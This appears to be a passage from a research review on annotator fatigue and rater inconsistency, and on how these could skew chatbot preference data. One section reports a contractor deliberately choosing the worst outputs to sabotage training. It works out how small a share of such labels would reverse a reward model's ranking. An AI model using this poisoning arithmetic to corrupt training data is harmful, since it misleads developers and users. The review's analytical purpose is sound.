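The researchers focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, or roughly five to seven hours of work. They counted a description or a question-answer pair as correct if a majority of other workers accepted it. To check these majority decisions, they judged 1,000 contributions themselves and agreed with the majority 98.2% of the time. They also sent 15,000 contributions to new voters six months later, and 99.3% of the decisions were the same.

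Average accuracy barely moved between the start and the end of a person's work:

| Job | Long-term workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Voting on question-answer pairs (agreement with the majority) | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues conclude that long-term fatigue had no significant effect. The largest change was in image descriptions, where the share of errors rose from 2.1% to 3.4%, a small change in percentage points but a relative increase of more than half.

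Other measures suggest that people were settling into routines. Descriptions became a little more repetitive: the share of unique two-word sequences fell from 82.4% to 78.4%, and for questions it fell from 60.7% to 54.0%. About 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers relied on stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. Their work was accurate but not very useful, so a simple accuracy score did not detect the problem.

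Voters also became faster, going from 4.5 seconds per question to 3.4. Their agreement with the majority didn't fall, so practice explains the speedup better than carelessness does.

### Changing the standard for payment

Hata and colleagues tested whether the workers were steady only because they had learned how careful they had to be to get paid. In a new job, people judged whether short phrases, such as "the zebras have stripes", correctly described part of an image. Each task had 58 of these questions, including three with known answers.

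A worker's rating was the percentage of the last 30 known-answer questions they had answered correctly. The researchers randomly assigned workers to a minimum rating of 96% or 70%. They also varied whether workers could see their rating and the minimum. Workers who fell below the minimum had their task rejected unless they answered all three known-answer questions in that task correctly.

Workers with the 70% minimum did more than they had to and did not become careless, even when they could see how much room they had. Among workers who could see their ratings, the average was 93.6% with the 70% minimum and 95.2% with the higher one. Among those who couldn't, the averages were 93.3% and 94.2%. These differences were not statistically significant.

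The minimum did affect how long people stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the high minimum and could see their rating, 200 stopped after their rating fell below 96%. Almost everyone with the visible low minimum continued after falling below it, and many recovered. Hata and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their care to the required standard, and that those who can't meet it leave.

Some of those who left were probably unlucky rather than bad at the task. With 30 known-answer questions, a 96% minimum allows only one mistake. In an earlier trial, the typical worker got 95.5% right, and a worker with that accuracy would make two or more mistakes in 30 questions about 39% of the time. A rule this strict removes some poor workers but also drives away many ordinary ones.

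The experiment was a better test of incentives than of fatigue. The 1,134 workers averaged about ten tasks each, or some 40 minutes of work, and fewer than a tenth reached the fiftieth task.

### Predicting later work from the first five tasks

If people's accuracy is as steady as these results suggest, a short trial should identify the good workers. Hata and colleagues tested this on question writers who had completed at least 200 tasks by predicting each person's accuracy over the final tenth of their work. Predicting the overall average of 87.8% for everyone gave a typical error of 6.9 percentage points. Using each person's average over their first five tasks reduced the error to 3.4 points.

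Five tasks contained about 70 question-answer pairs, so the sample was larger than it sounds. Averaging the first 200 tasks reduced the error only slightly, to 3.0 points. With the same 200 tasks, a curve that allowed for early learning had an error of 1.4 points.

These figures apply to people who stayed. Only 128 of the 2,179 question writers reached 100 tasks, and fewer reached 200. The test therefore can't show whether five good tasks would predict the later work of someone who lost interest after 50 but had to continue.

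### The freedom to stop

Image labellers on Mechanical Turk may not behave like TOEFL raters under the same conditions, mainly because the labellers can take a break or leave whenever they like, while the raters have a shift to finish.

Dropout can create a false impression of stability. If the weaker workers leave early, the average for those who remain will rise and may hide a decline in each of them. Hata and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by comparing the same people at the start and end of their work, but a subtler problem remains because the workers chose when to stop.

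Suppose that ten raters are each 95% accurate when fresh and 85% accurate when tired, and that five of them tire after three hours. If those five go home when they tire, all the recorded work will be 95% accurate and will show no decline. If everyone has to stay for eight hours, the same five will still tire after three hours, and average accuracy will fall to 90% for the rest of the day.

Hata and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, contrasting their workers with US Air Force crews, whose performance deteriorated during long compulsory shifts. They also cite a study of data entry in which people misjudged how much rest they needed, so the freedom to stop may not prevent every lapse. The explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies randomly assigned some people to a fixed shift and let others leave when they wished.

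Dropout can't explain why the choices between candidates stayed stable, because so few people left. The most likely reason is that 30 short choices weren't enough to tire people who were used to surveys.

### Months can hide hours

The image study also measured time differently from the TOEFL experiment. Hata and colleagues expressed each person's progress as a percentage of all the tasks that person eventually completed. For someone who worked every evening for two months, the first and last tenths would each cover about six evenings. If that person grew careless late every evening and recovered by the next, the average quality of their work would be much the same in both tenths.

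So steady performance over several months is compatible with the loss of accuracy that Ling and colleagues found on longer shifts and sessions. It is evidence against a lasting decline from boredom with a project, at least in simple tasks that people are free to leave. But agreement fell from batch to batch among the three students who labelled tweets for Abdulmumin and colleagues.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. Seeing whether a zebra has stripes takes only a glance, so a tired person gains little by looking less carefully. A TOEFL rater has to listen to an answer, consider several qualities at once and place it on a scale, which leaves more room for error. The rater's standards can also shift without the rater noticing.

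A rater's standards can shift without lowering accuracy. Suppose a rater scores 100 answers, ten of them one step too low and ten one step too high. The rater is right 80% of the time, and the average score is correct. Later, in a more lenient mood, the rater scores five answers too low and 15 too high. Accuracy is still 80%, but the average has risen by a tenth of a step. Stable accuracy in one study is therefore consistent with drifting scores in another, and a company that relies on average scores needs to check both accuracy and drift.

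The results suggest that long fixed schedules reduce accuracy in demanding judgements, that easy checks stay accurate when people can leave, and that a few dozen quick comparisons do little harm. If so, contracted raters who score AI answers all day have more in common with the TOEFL raters than with the image labellers, even if the labellers worked longer in total. The TOEFL result deserves the most weight for raters on full-day shifts, though its six-hour schedule is only the best of the four that Ling and colleagues tried.

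### Answers that take minutes to check

None of these studies required people to look anything up. The candidates' attributes were on the screen, the zebra was in the picture, and the spoken answer was in the recording. A long chatbot answer, by contrast, may contain claims that a rater can verify only by searching elsewhere.

This changes how much time a tired rater can save by being careless. If an answer takes two minutes to read and contains 12 claims that each take a minute to check, a rater who skips the checks finishes in two minutes instead of 14. In the image-voting job, even an instant answer would have saved less than five seconds. Steady work in that job is therefore poor evidence that raters would stay careful when skipping the checks saves 12 minutes per answer.

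The short trial that worked for question writers might also fail here. If one answer in 20 contains a serious factual error, there is only about a 23% chance that the first five answers a rater sees will include one, so a person who never checks anything could pass with perfect marks. Planting errors in the trial answers would help, but would show only whether the rater checks facts at the beginning.

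A majority vote also can't be trusted to supply the right answers for AI responses, although it could for images. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors when the text was assertive. If most raters miss the same false claim, the one who catches it will seem inaccurate, and if raters skip more checks over time, their agreement could appear to improve.

Ling and colleagues' use of true scores offers a better model. A researcher could plant answers with known factual errors throughout fixed shifts of different lengths, then count how many the raters catch each hour. Performance might decline faster than it did among the TOEFL raters, because checking facts is tedious and easy to skip, or more slowly, at least at first, if raters learn which kinds of claims a chatbot tends to get wrong.

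## A Setswana dataset in which agreement fell from batch to batch

Hata and colleagues' image labellers stayed accurate for months, but the three students who labelled tweets for Abdulmumin and colleagues agreed with one another less and less over time. The students were undergraduates in African languages and native speakers of Setswana, which about eight million people speak, mainly in South Africa and Botswana. They practised on 65 tweets in two rounds, discussing their disagreements in between, and then had seven batches of 500 to label independently. They could label each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The labelling software recorded the time of every label, so the researchers could measure the decline in agreement and look for its cause.

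### The fall in kappa

Kappa fell from 0.92 in batch 1 to 0.60 in batch 7, and more than half of that drop happened between batch 4 (0.82) and batch 5 (0.64). Two students gave different labels to about 6% of the tweets in the first batch, 14% in the fourth, 29% in the fifth and 32% in the last. With 500 tweets in a batch, kappa has a standard error of about 0.02, so a drop of 0.18 is far too large to come from chance differences between the tweets in each batch.

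The overall agreement figure of 0.76, rated "excellent", does not show that the last three batches all scored below 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that every project report agreement batch by batch, which takes no extra effort.

An overall kappa of 0.76 implies about 2,080 disagreements between pairs of students. Of these, 1,448 were between negative and neutral, and 420 were between positive and neutral. The guidelines told students to label a factual statement about a bad event neutral and an explicit criticism negative, but irony and hints fit neither rule clearly. Abdulmumin and colleagues accept this ambiguity but attribute the late decline in agreement to the rating process, because confusion increased across the labels generally in the last batches.

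### Longer runs of the same label

Someone who has stopped thinking about each tweet may give the same label several times in a row, so the researchers measured run length, the number of consecutive identical labels from a student. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 by batches 6 and 7. The rise was clear for two of the students and weaker for the third. The same two also produced more runs of five or more from batch 5 onwards, as agreement dropped.

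This looks like labelling on autopilot, but the mix of labels also affects run length. If each label is independent of the one before, the average run is

1 / (1 − the sum of the squared label shares)

The final dataset is about 42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, which would give an average run of 1.56 identical labels by chance. A batch that was 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would give 1.85. The students' longer runs could therefore simply reflect later batches that contained more tweets of one kind, or two students who had begun to favour one label. To rule this out, a researcher could shuffle each student's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

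Survey researchers have had mixed results with similar measures. *Careless responding detection revisited* compared 14 signs of careless answering and found that the longest run of identical answers was always among the least accurate. It did especially badly when people were careless for only part of the questionnaire, as a tired rater probably would be. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* explains that the measure needs questions on different traits, because otherwise an honest person with an extreme trait looks careless. Similarly, an honest rater would look careless after giving the same label to ten tweets in a row that complained about the same politician.

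Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. That threshold would be useless in a chatbot safety test where 90% of the answers are safe, because even a perfectly careful rater would average runs of about 5.6.

### Speed, length and language

The students also got faster, but speed is a poor explanation for their disagreement. The median time between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by batch 6. The biggest increase in speed came between batches 1 and 2, when agreement was stable, and practice is a good explanation for that early change. Agreement fell most after the students had stopped speeding up. Tweets that all three labelled alike had also taken them about as long as tweets they disagreed on.

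The researchers then checked whether some tweets were harder to label. Setswana shares much of its vocabulary with Northern Sotho, and a language-identification program ranked Setswana first for 2,497 tweets and second for 1,058. Kappa was 0.757 in both groups. Length also made little difference, as kappa fell only from 0.77 for the shortest tweets to 0.73 for the longest.

Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude from this that difficulty was not the main cause of disagreement. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because neither measure detects irony or indirect criticism, which they identify as the main source of confusion. They don't report whether they assigned tweets to batches at random. If they didn't, more political commentary in the later batches could have lowered agreement without any change in the students.

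### The time between the first and last rater

The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first student's label for a tweet and the last student's:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Randolph's kappa assumes the same chance agreement for every tweet, so the average of the four figures, weighted by the number of tweets, should equal the overall kappa. It is 0.755, which matches the reported 0.757 apart from rounding. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't explain why the groups differ, because the average would match however the tweets were divided.

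Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy and similar ideas about borderline cases. They say the most effective change their results support is setting a short, fixed window for labelling each batch, such as 48 hours. Where possible, they would have all the raters label the same tweets together in live online sessions.

The figures don't fit this explanation very well. Agreement falls from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap passes a minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. A rater's energy or understanding of sarcasm is unlikely to change that much in half an hour and then hold steady until the next morning. The second group has only 120 tweets, so its figure is rough, but the first group still looks like a special case.

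Three students labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, which is unlikely to happen by chance. If three people start a batch together and work at the same average pace, with each person's time per tweet varying by about 10 seconds, two of them will typically be a minute apart after 18 tweets and more than two minutes apart after 100. The students were probably keeping pace on purpose, perhaps by sitting together and talking about the hard tweets. They could have done this even though the software hid each student's labels from the others.

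If the raters did talk, the early batches had three labels per tweet but fewer than three independent opinions, and their high agreement was partly misleading. A comparison with an earlier project supports this suspicion. *NaijaSenti* (Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues, 2022) used the same five labels and software for tweets in four Nigerian languages, with three native speakers for each language. Agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 on Fleiss' kappa, which resembles Cohen's but allows more than two raters. Assuming a constant mix of labels, the last Setswana batch, batch 7, would score about 0.50, which is within that range, but the tweets labelled within a minute would score about 0.97, which is far above it.

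So kappa may have fallen partly because the students stopped working together and began working alone, without becoming less careful. Their labels might even have become more useful, since three independent opinions give more information about an ambiguous tweet than one shared opinion. This is a guess based on the timing, and the researchers don't discuss it.

### Exams, boredom and drifting standards

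The time gap between raters grew as other conditions changed. Batches 1 to 3 fell in ordinary teaching weeks in March, and the first two had average gaps of less than a day. Batch 5 coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of the first quarter. Batch 7 lasted a month, with an average gap of more than 20 days, and two students finished it the day before a pre-exam period began. Abdulmumin and colleagues think academic pressure made the students spread out their work. But the same pressure could also have made them careless. If so, it would have caused both the long gaps and the disagreements, and shortening the gaps would not restore agreement.

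Tiredness from the rating itself seems less likely. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, the seven batches took each student between 9 and 20 hours over ten weeks. That is two or three days' work for one of the TOEFL raters. The students may still have been bored, or tired from studying.

Another possibility is that the students' standards drifted. People sometimes change their minds about the same item. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart, in four language tasks. They repeated their own label 74% of the time, while two different workers agreed 67% of the time. The items had divided earlier raters, so both rates would be higher on ordinary material.

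In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), workers rated how positive or negative 180 words and phrases were, then rated them again a few minutes to a few days later. The longer the interval, the less consistent their ratings were. Forgetting may explain some of this, because a person can repeat an answer from memory after ten minutes but has to judge again after three days. The result applies only partly to the Setswana students, because memory can't help two different raters agree.

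Drift also gives a different reason to expect late disagreement. If each student's standards drifted separately after training, then by May they would have disagreed even when labelling the same tweet at the same time. Their disagreement would depend on how long ago they last discussed examples, not on the time between their labels, so a 48-hour window would do little. Regular discussion of difficult cases might help, but after every batch the Nigerian raters discussed the tweets that had split them three ways, and their agreement still fell.

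Some of this can be tested with *setswana-sentiment*, a public dataset from Data Science for Social Impact, the research group behind the study. It contains 3,555 tweets with information about each student's labels. Each tweet has three pairs of raters, and the time between their labels can differ from pair to pair. Suppose students A and B labelled a tweet within an hour of each other and C labelled it a week later. If longer gaps reduce agreement, A and B should agree more often than A and C. Exams or topic could not easily explain the difference, because the tweet and the batch are the same. Repeating the comparison for tweets that a different student labelled last would show whether one careless student was responsible.

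The gap can't explain the whole decline unless agreement keeps falling as gaps get longer. If it mattered only whether a gap exceeded a day, no batch should have scored much below 0.65, but batch 7 scored 0.60.

### Campaign length and batch size

All seven batches had 500 tweets, so the study can show that agreement fell over the campaign, but not whether larger batches produce worse labels. Muhammad and colleagues also kept their batches the same size, at 1,000 tweets. They had expected agreement to improve with experience, but it declined over about 30 batches in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, with the smallest decline in Igbo. They didn't investigate the cause. The two projects share some researchers and methods, but the raters were different people working in different languages.

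A longer campaign doesn't always reduce agreement. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues written by an AI. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, and then the first 30 again. Repeating the same dialogues ensured that the later ones weren't harder. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.319 the first time and 0.327 the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

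These raters spent about six minutes on each dialogue, or more than 20 hours in four weeks, so they probably worked more hours than the Setswana students over a shorter period. They sped up by about 40 seconds per dialogue and reported a heavier workload at the end, yet their agreement stayed steady. But agreement was low from the start, and a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues may have offset any decline.

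There is less direct evidence on batch size. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (2017) analysed jobs on a large crowdsourcing marketplace and found that workers disagreed less on jobs with more items. But a "batch" there was a whole posted job, which many workers might share, so batch size didn't measure one person's workload. Companies that post thousands of items may also write better instructions and attract more experienced workers.

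An experiment could separate the effects of batch size and campaign length by giving every rater the same 3,500 items over the same ten weeks. Half the groups of three would receive them in 35 batches of 100 and the other half in seven batches of 500, with each batch finished in one sitting. Comparing the two halves in the same week would show the effect of batch size, and comparing early weeks with late ones would show the effect of campaign length. Within each half, the raters in some groups would label each item at the same hour in separate rooms, while those in other groups would label it several days apart. This would test the timing explanation without letting raters talk to each other.

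The items would need to be in random order, with a similar mix in every batch, because how common a category is can change how readily people apply it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* took that precaution by keeping some older papers in its second batch. Repeating a few dozen items in the first, middle and last weeks would show whether each rater's standards had changed. There would also need to be many groups, since one careless rater affects two of the three pairs in a group.

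For AI responses, the repeated items may be the most valuable part. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) shows how inconsistent people can be when they score chatbots, using examples from PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Another gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such inconsistencies are. But a project that collects only one rating per answer can't measure agreement between raters, so it would need repeated items to notice a decline like the one in the Setswana data.

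## Preference labels for chatbots and the working conditions behind them

Labels for web pages, speech recordings and tweets differ from the preference labels that developers use to train chatbots. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that tired or distressed raters could change preference labels too, and therefore what a chatbot learns. They present a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but don't measure any effect.

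### From a rater's state to a chatbot's answers

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the scores depend on the rater's state, so the same person might prefer A when rested and B when exhausted or upset:

P(A beats B in a given state) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score in that state − B's score in that state))

Preference datasets rarely record anyone's state, so the reward model learns from a mixture. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing A by δ, then across the whole dataset

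P(A beats B) = p + f × δ

where p is the probability for raters in their usual state.

Collecting more labels doesn't shrink f × δ. The effects of altered states can cancel out, for instance if tiredness makes some raters favour long answers and others short ones. But they leave a lasting shift if they mostly push in one direction, which is more likely when raters work the same shifts for the same firm and read the same upsetting material.

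Raters who tired on different days for unrelated reasons would shift the average just as much as raters who tired at the same time, provided that tiredness affected their choices in the same way. Correlation between raters mainly makes the shift harder to measure. With the clustered raters described earlier, a shift of three points could easily be mistaken for chance.

The last step is training the chatbot itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that a fifth of the labels come from raters in an altered state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. This shifts the overall preference by 0.2 × 0.15, or three percentage points. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the probability that raters prefer the one of that kind rises from 50% to 53%, and the gap between the two answers' scores grows from 0 to 0.12.

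Training makes high-scoring answers more common, while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, a change of Δr in the score gap multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. A change of 0.12 raises the odds by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triples them when λ is 0.1. The same small shift in the labels could therefore be trivial or serious depending on λ, which has nothing to do with the raters. Nobody has measured f or δ for real preference raters, so the three points are only an illustration.

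### Guessing weakens the signal, but shortcuts can reverse it

The effect of fatigue depends largely on what raters do when they are tired. Suppose that fresh raters prefer the better of two answers 60% of the time. If half of the labels come from tired raters who guess, that rate falls to 55%, as in the earlier coin-flip example, and the score gap halves from 0.41 to 0.20. The reward model still ranks the better answer higher, and would do so as long as some raters did not guess. A developer could make up for much of the lost signal by weakening the penalty.

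Suppose that tired raters pick whichever answer looks tidier, and that in these pairs the tidier answer is usually the worse one. If tired raters choose the better answer only 30% of the time, an even mix of fresh and tired raters chooses it 45% of the time. The gap is then −0.20, and the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher. The order reverses once tired raters supply more than a third of the labels.

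The ranking is most likely to reverse when fresh raters only narrowly prefer one answer. If they had chosen the better answer 90% of the time, the same even mix would give 60%, and the better answer would still rank first.

Guessing can also distort what a chatbot learns if raters guess about only some qualities. A tired rater may stop checking facts but still notice rudeness. Training would then reward accuracy less, relative to politeness.

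The usual test of a reward model would miss all this, because the labels that developers hold back for testing typically come from the same raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rightly call this a blind spot. In the example with the shortcut, a model that always scores the worse answer higher matches 55% of those labels, compared with 45% for one that always scores the better answer higher.

### What strained raters might reward

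Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus more on distress than on ordinary tiredness. They predict that raters under sustained strain will favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and postpone practical advice. A chatbot trained on such preferences should respond this way to grieving or lonely users, but not to someone asking a factual question. A chatbot trained simply to be warm should be about equally warm in both cases.

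Their audit would look for the difference using 200 prompts, with 50 each about traumatic loss, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases such as hints of suicidal thoughts. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times, and software would measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears and the ratio of validation to advice. A proposed pilot would take these measurements at three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model.

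The psychology is the weakest part of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's argument. They draw on research into how distressed people seek comfort, but a strained rater might just as well lose patience with emotional language. Scores at Bing rose during daytime sessions and fell during night ones, so even the direction of a fatigue effect is hard to predict.

The paper accepts that a positive audit wouldn't identify the cause either. A company may deliberately train its chatbot to comfort distressed people, which would produce the same pattern even with rested raters. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to the material, and only someone with individual raters' records can test that.

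### The same person, a different score

There is better evidence that people's ratings of chatbots are unstable, whatever the reason. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where one person rated two very similar items. People score chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot in PluriHarms, both on a scale of about 100 points. The researchers used a language model to find similar items and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

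By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Both percentages should be read with caution. The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile, because the paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all the PRISM pairs. If four-fifths of them differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average, yet the 44 inconsistent pairs that were exact repeats differed by an average of only 35. The true rate of inconsistency in PRISM could be higher than 20%.

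The PluriHarms total includes four pairs of requests in which one was more harmful than the other, so a difference of 15 points might be correct. The other three pairs are a fairer test because each states the same request in different words. In those pairs, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

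The exact repeats in PRISM are the most striking because the item had not changed. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real opinion and 14 to raters forming a preference on the spot. They based these labels largely on the content, reasoning that nobody has firm views about a greeting. They didn't know how long anyone had been working, so tiredness could explain any of the cases.

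Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation for their results because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. But a tired rater can pass an easy check and still give careless scores. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation between raters. This fits the idea that temporary states, such as fatigue, affect ratings, but it fits randomness equally well.

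In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the raters also gave lower harm scores, by 13 points on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The upper limit of the scale could explain the link between inconsistency and lower scores without any difference in care, because someone who scores nearly every dangerous request close to 100 will have a high average and almost no room to be inconsistent. The link may therefore be unrelated to Beck's finding that hate speech ratings became more lenient as people worked.

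Because people's ratings are inconsistent, a single rating is a poor guide to what a person thinks. To show that workload causes the inconsistency, the researchers would have to find more of it late in a session than early on.

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that quality declined over time in side-by-side comparisons of AI answers. Five professional raters picked a winner, five used a five-point scale, and five moved sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each answer. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third, which used the method Du proposed.

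With only five raters in each group, one person could account for the whole difference between the groups. If four of the raters picking winners had declined by 0.03 per hour and the fifth by 0.28, the group's average decline would still be 0.08. Du gives no margins of error for these rates and doesn't explain what a loss of 0.08 in quality means in practice. The result justifies a larger study but is too weak to use in planning shifts.

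### Time limits, pay and waiting

More is known about raters' working conditions than about how those conditions affect the labels. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. It was published in September 2025 by AWU-CWA, the union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour, and they were paid for a median of 29 hours a week.

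Some employers set an estimated time for each task. More than half of the workers given these estimates said the times were often too short for accurate work. Of all workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their jobs.

The union campaigns for these workers, and 160 people can't represent a whole industry. The term "data workers" also includes people who judge search results, not just chatbot raters. Pay varies widely. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) mentions rates above $50 an hour for some assignments on OpenAI's models.

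Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes working against a timer. After a career in government, Salomons took up AI training work, which included reviewing AI outputs and other small tasks. The platform calculated performance from the time spent, and workers who went over the limit lost the task to someone else. Salomons calls this "a crazy reverse incentive" for work that needs accuracy.

If the platform worked as Salomons describes, a timer could lower quality without tiring anyone. Suppose a long answer takes 14 minutes to check and the limit is 10. A careful rater must either skip some checks or lose the item to someone else, who faces the same choice. Eventually someone will skip checks and finish in time, and that person's label will enter the dataset. There may be no record of the attempts that timed out.

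Maddalena found, however, that time limits improved ratings of web pages, where a quick look may be enough. A limit that suits web pages could be far too short for other kinds of items.

Insecure work can also lengthen sessions. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) follows a worker under the pseudonym Katya. She found work through Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce AI training data, but her first project stopped after two days and was soon cancelled. Another offer arrived 45 minutes before an introductory meeting at 6:30 on a Sunday evening. Katya joined and rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep.

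Hata and colleagues suggested that their image labellers stayed accurate because they could stop at any time. Katya could stop too, but she had just seen a project disappear while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. A worker in that position may keep going long after a less anxious one would have taken a break.

All of this is testimony about working conditions. Neither the survey nor the two personal accounts compares labels made under pressure with labels made without it. The survey shows that many workers believe accuracy suffers, but not how often their labels were wrong or in which direction.

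### Inside OpenAI's rating projects

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways distress could affect preference labels. Raters might carry it over from safety work, such as screening violent material, or come across upsetting conversations while comparing answers. Most public evidence of strain comes from safety work and content moderation, with much less about people who rate ordinary chatbot answers.

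*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, makes the second route more plausible. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise a set of possible replies. Under their instructions, replies should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". The contractors also help make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

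People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, so some of these conversations are likely to be distressing. A rater who has just read several of them may judge the warmth of the next reply differently. Cox's article is mainly about privacy and doesn't report any such change. OpenAI told Cox that it uses software to try to remove personal information before the contractors see a conversation, and it acknowledges in its description of the software that mistakes occur. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

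### Raters who use AI

Some raters cope with the work by giving it to a chatbot. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), three contractors on OpenAI projects said that the rules forbid this, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One said that colleagues use AI "all the time". According to an internal document, more than 10,000 contractors worked on some projects, so three accounts can't establish how common the practice is.

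One contractor admitted using AI and said they needed "a little boost" in a job that brought them no joy. That sounds more like boredom than exhaustion, and it is close to satisficing.

Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), which quotes from the article, also reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the firings.

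AI use is hard to detect, partly because the contractors who check other people's work are told that AI detectors are unreliable and not to use them. They look instead for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. But when a rater only has to click on the better answer, there is no prose to inspect.

Raters' use of AI can make the data look better. Suppose that raters working alone choose the better answer 60% of the time, so that two of them agree on 52% of pairs. If half of the labels then come from raters who follow the same chatbot, and the chatbot always picks the worse answer, agreement rises to 58%. That looks like an improvement, but the share of labels for the better answer falls from 60% to 30%. Because the chatbot doesn't tire, the labels also might show no decline over a shift even if the raters were exhausted.

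The same problem can arise when developers openly replace raters with AI. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3. If GPT-4o had picked up a bias from its own raters, it could have passed that bias to Tulu 3, which those people never rated.

Another contractor told Cox about choosing outputs at random, or deliberately picking the worst one, to sabotage the models. Random choices only shrink the score gap, but deliberately bad choices can reverse it. If fresh raters prefer the better answer 60% of the time, saboteurs would need to supply just over one label in six to reverse the result. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is about right for a lone saboteur, since one rater in 300 would move the result only from 60% to 59.8%.

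### The records that would allow a test

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, and often when the rater made it. Some identify the rater by a code, but many don't do so reliably. They usually lack records of time on task, breaks, workload and the items the rater had seen earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues add that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same answer twice.

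Without records of who rated each pair and under what conditions, researchers cannot distinguish fatigue from other causes of a change in preferences. For example, raters might choose the longer answer in 52% of pairs in the morning and 57% in the evening. If the dataset has no rater codes, the evening raters may be different people. If it has codes but no record of breaks, a rater who labeled a pair at 8 pm could have been in their first hour of work or their ninth. If the earlier items are missing, the raters could have been reacting to a run of short, poor answers. And if the developer switched to a new version of the chatbot at lunchtime, the longer answers may really have been better in the evening.

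Timestamps can fill some of the gaps. At Bing, Thomas and colleagues used pauses of more than an hour to separate sessions. This is less reliable for chatbot ratings, because a 20-minute pause might be a rest, a careful fact-check or an unpaid wait for the next task. In the union's survey, two-thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, so even a complete record of paid time would understate the time some of them spent there.

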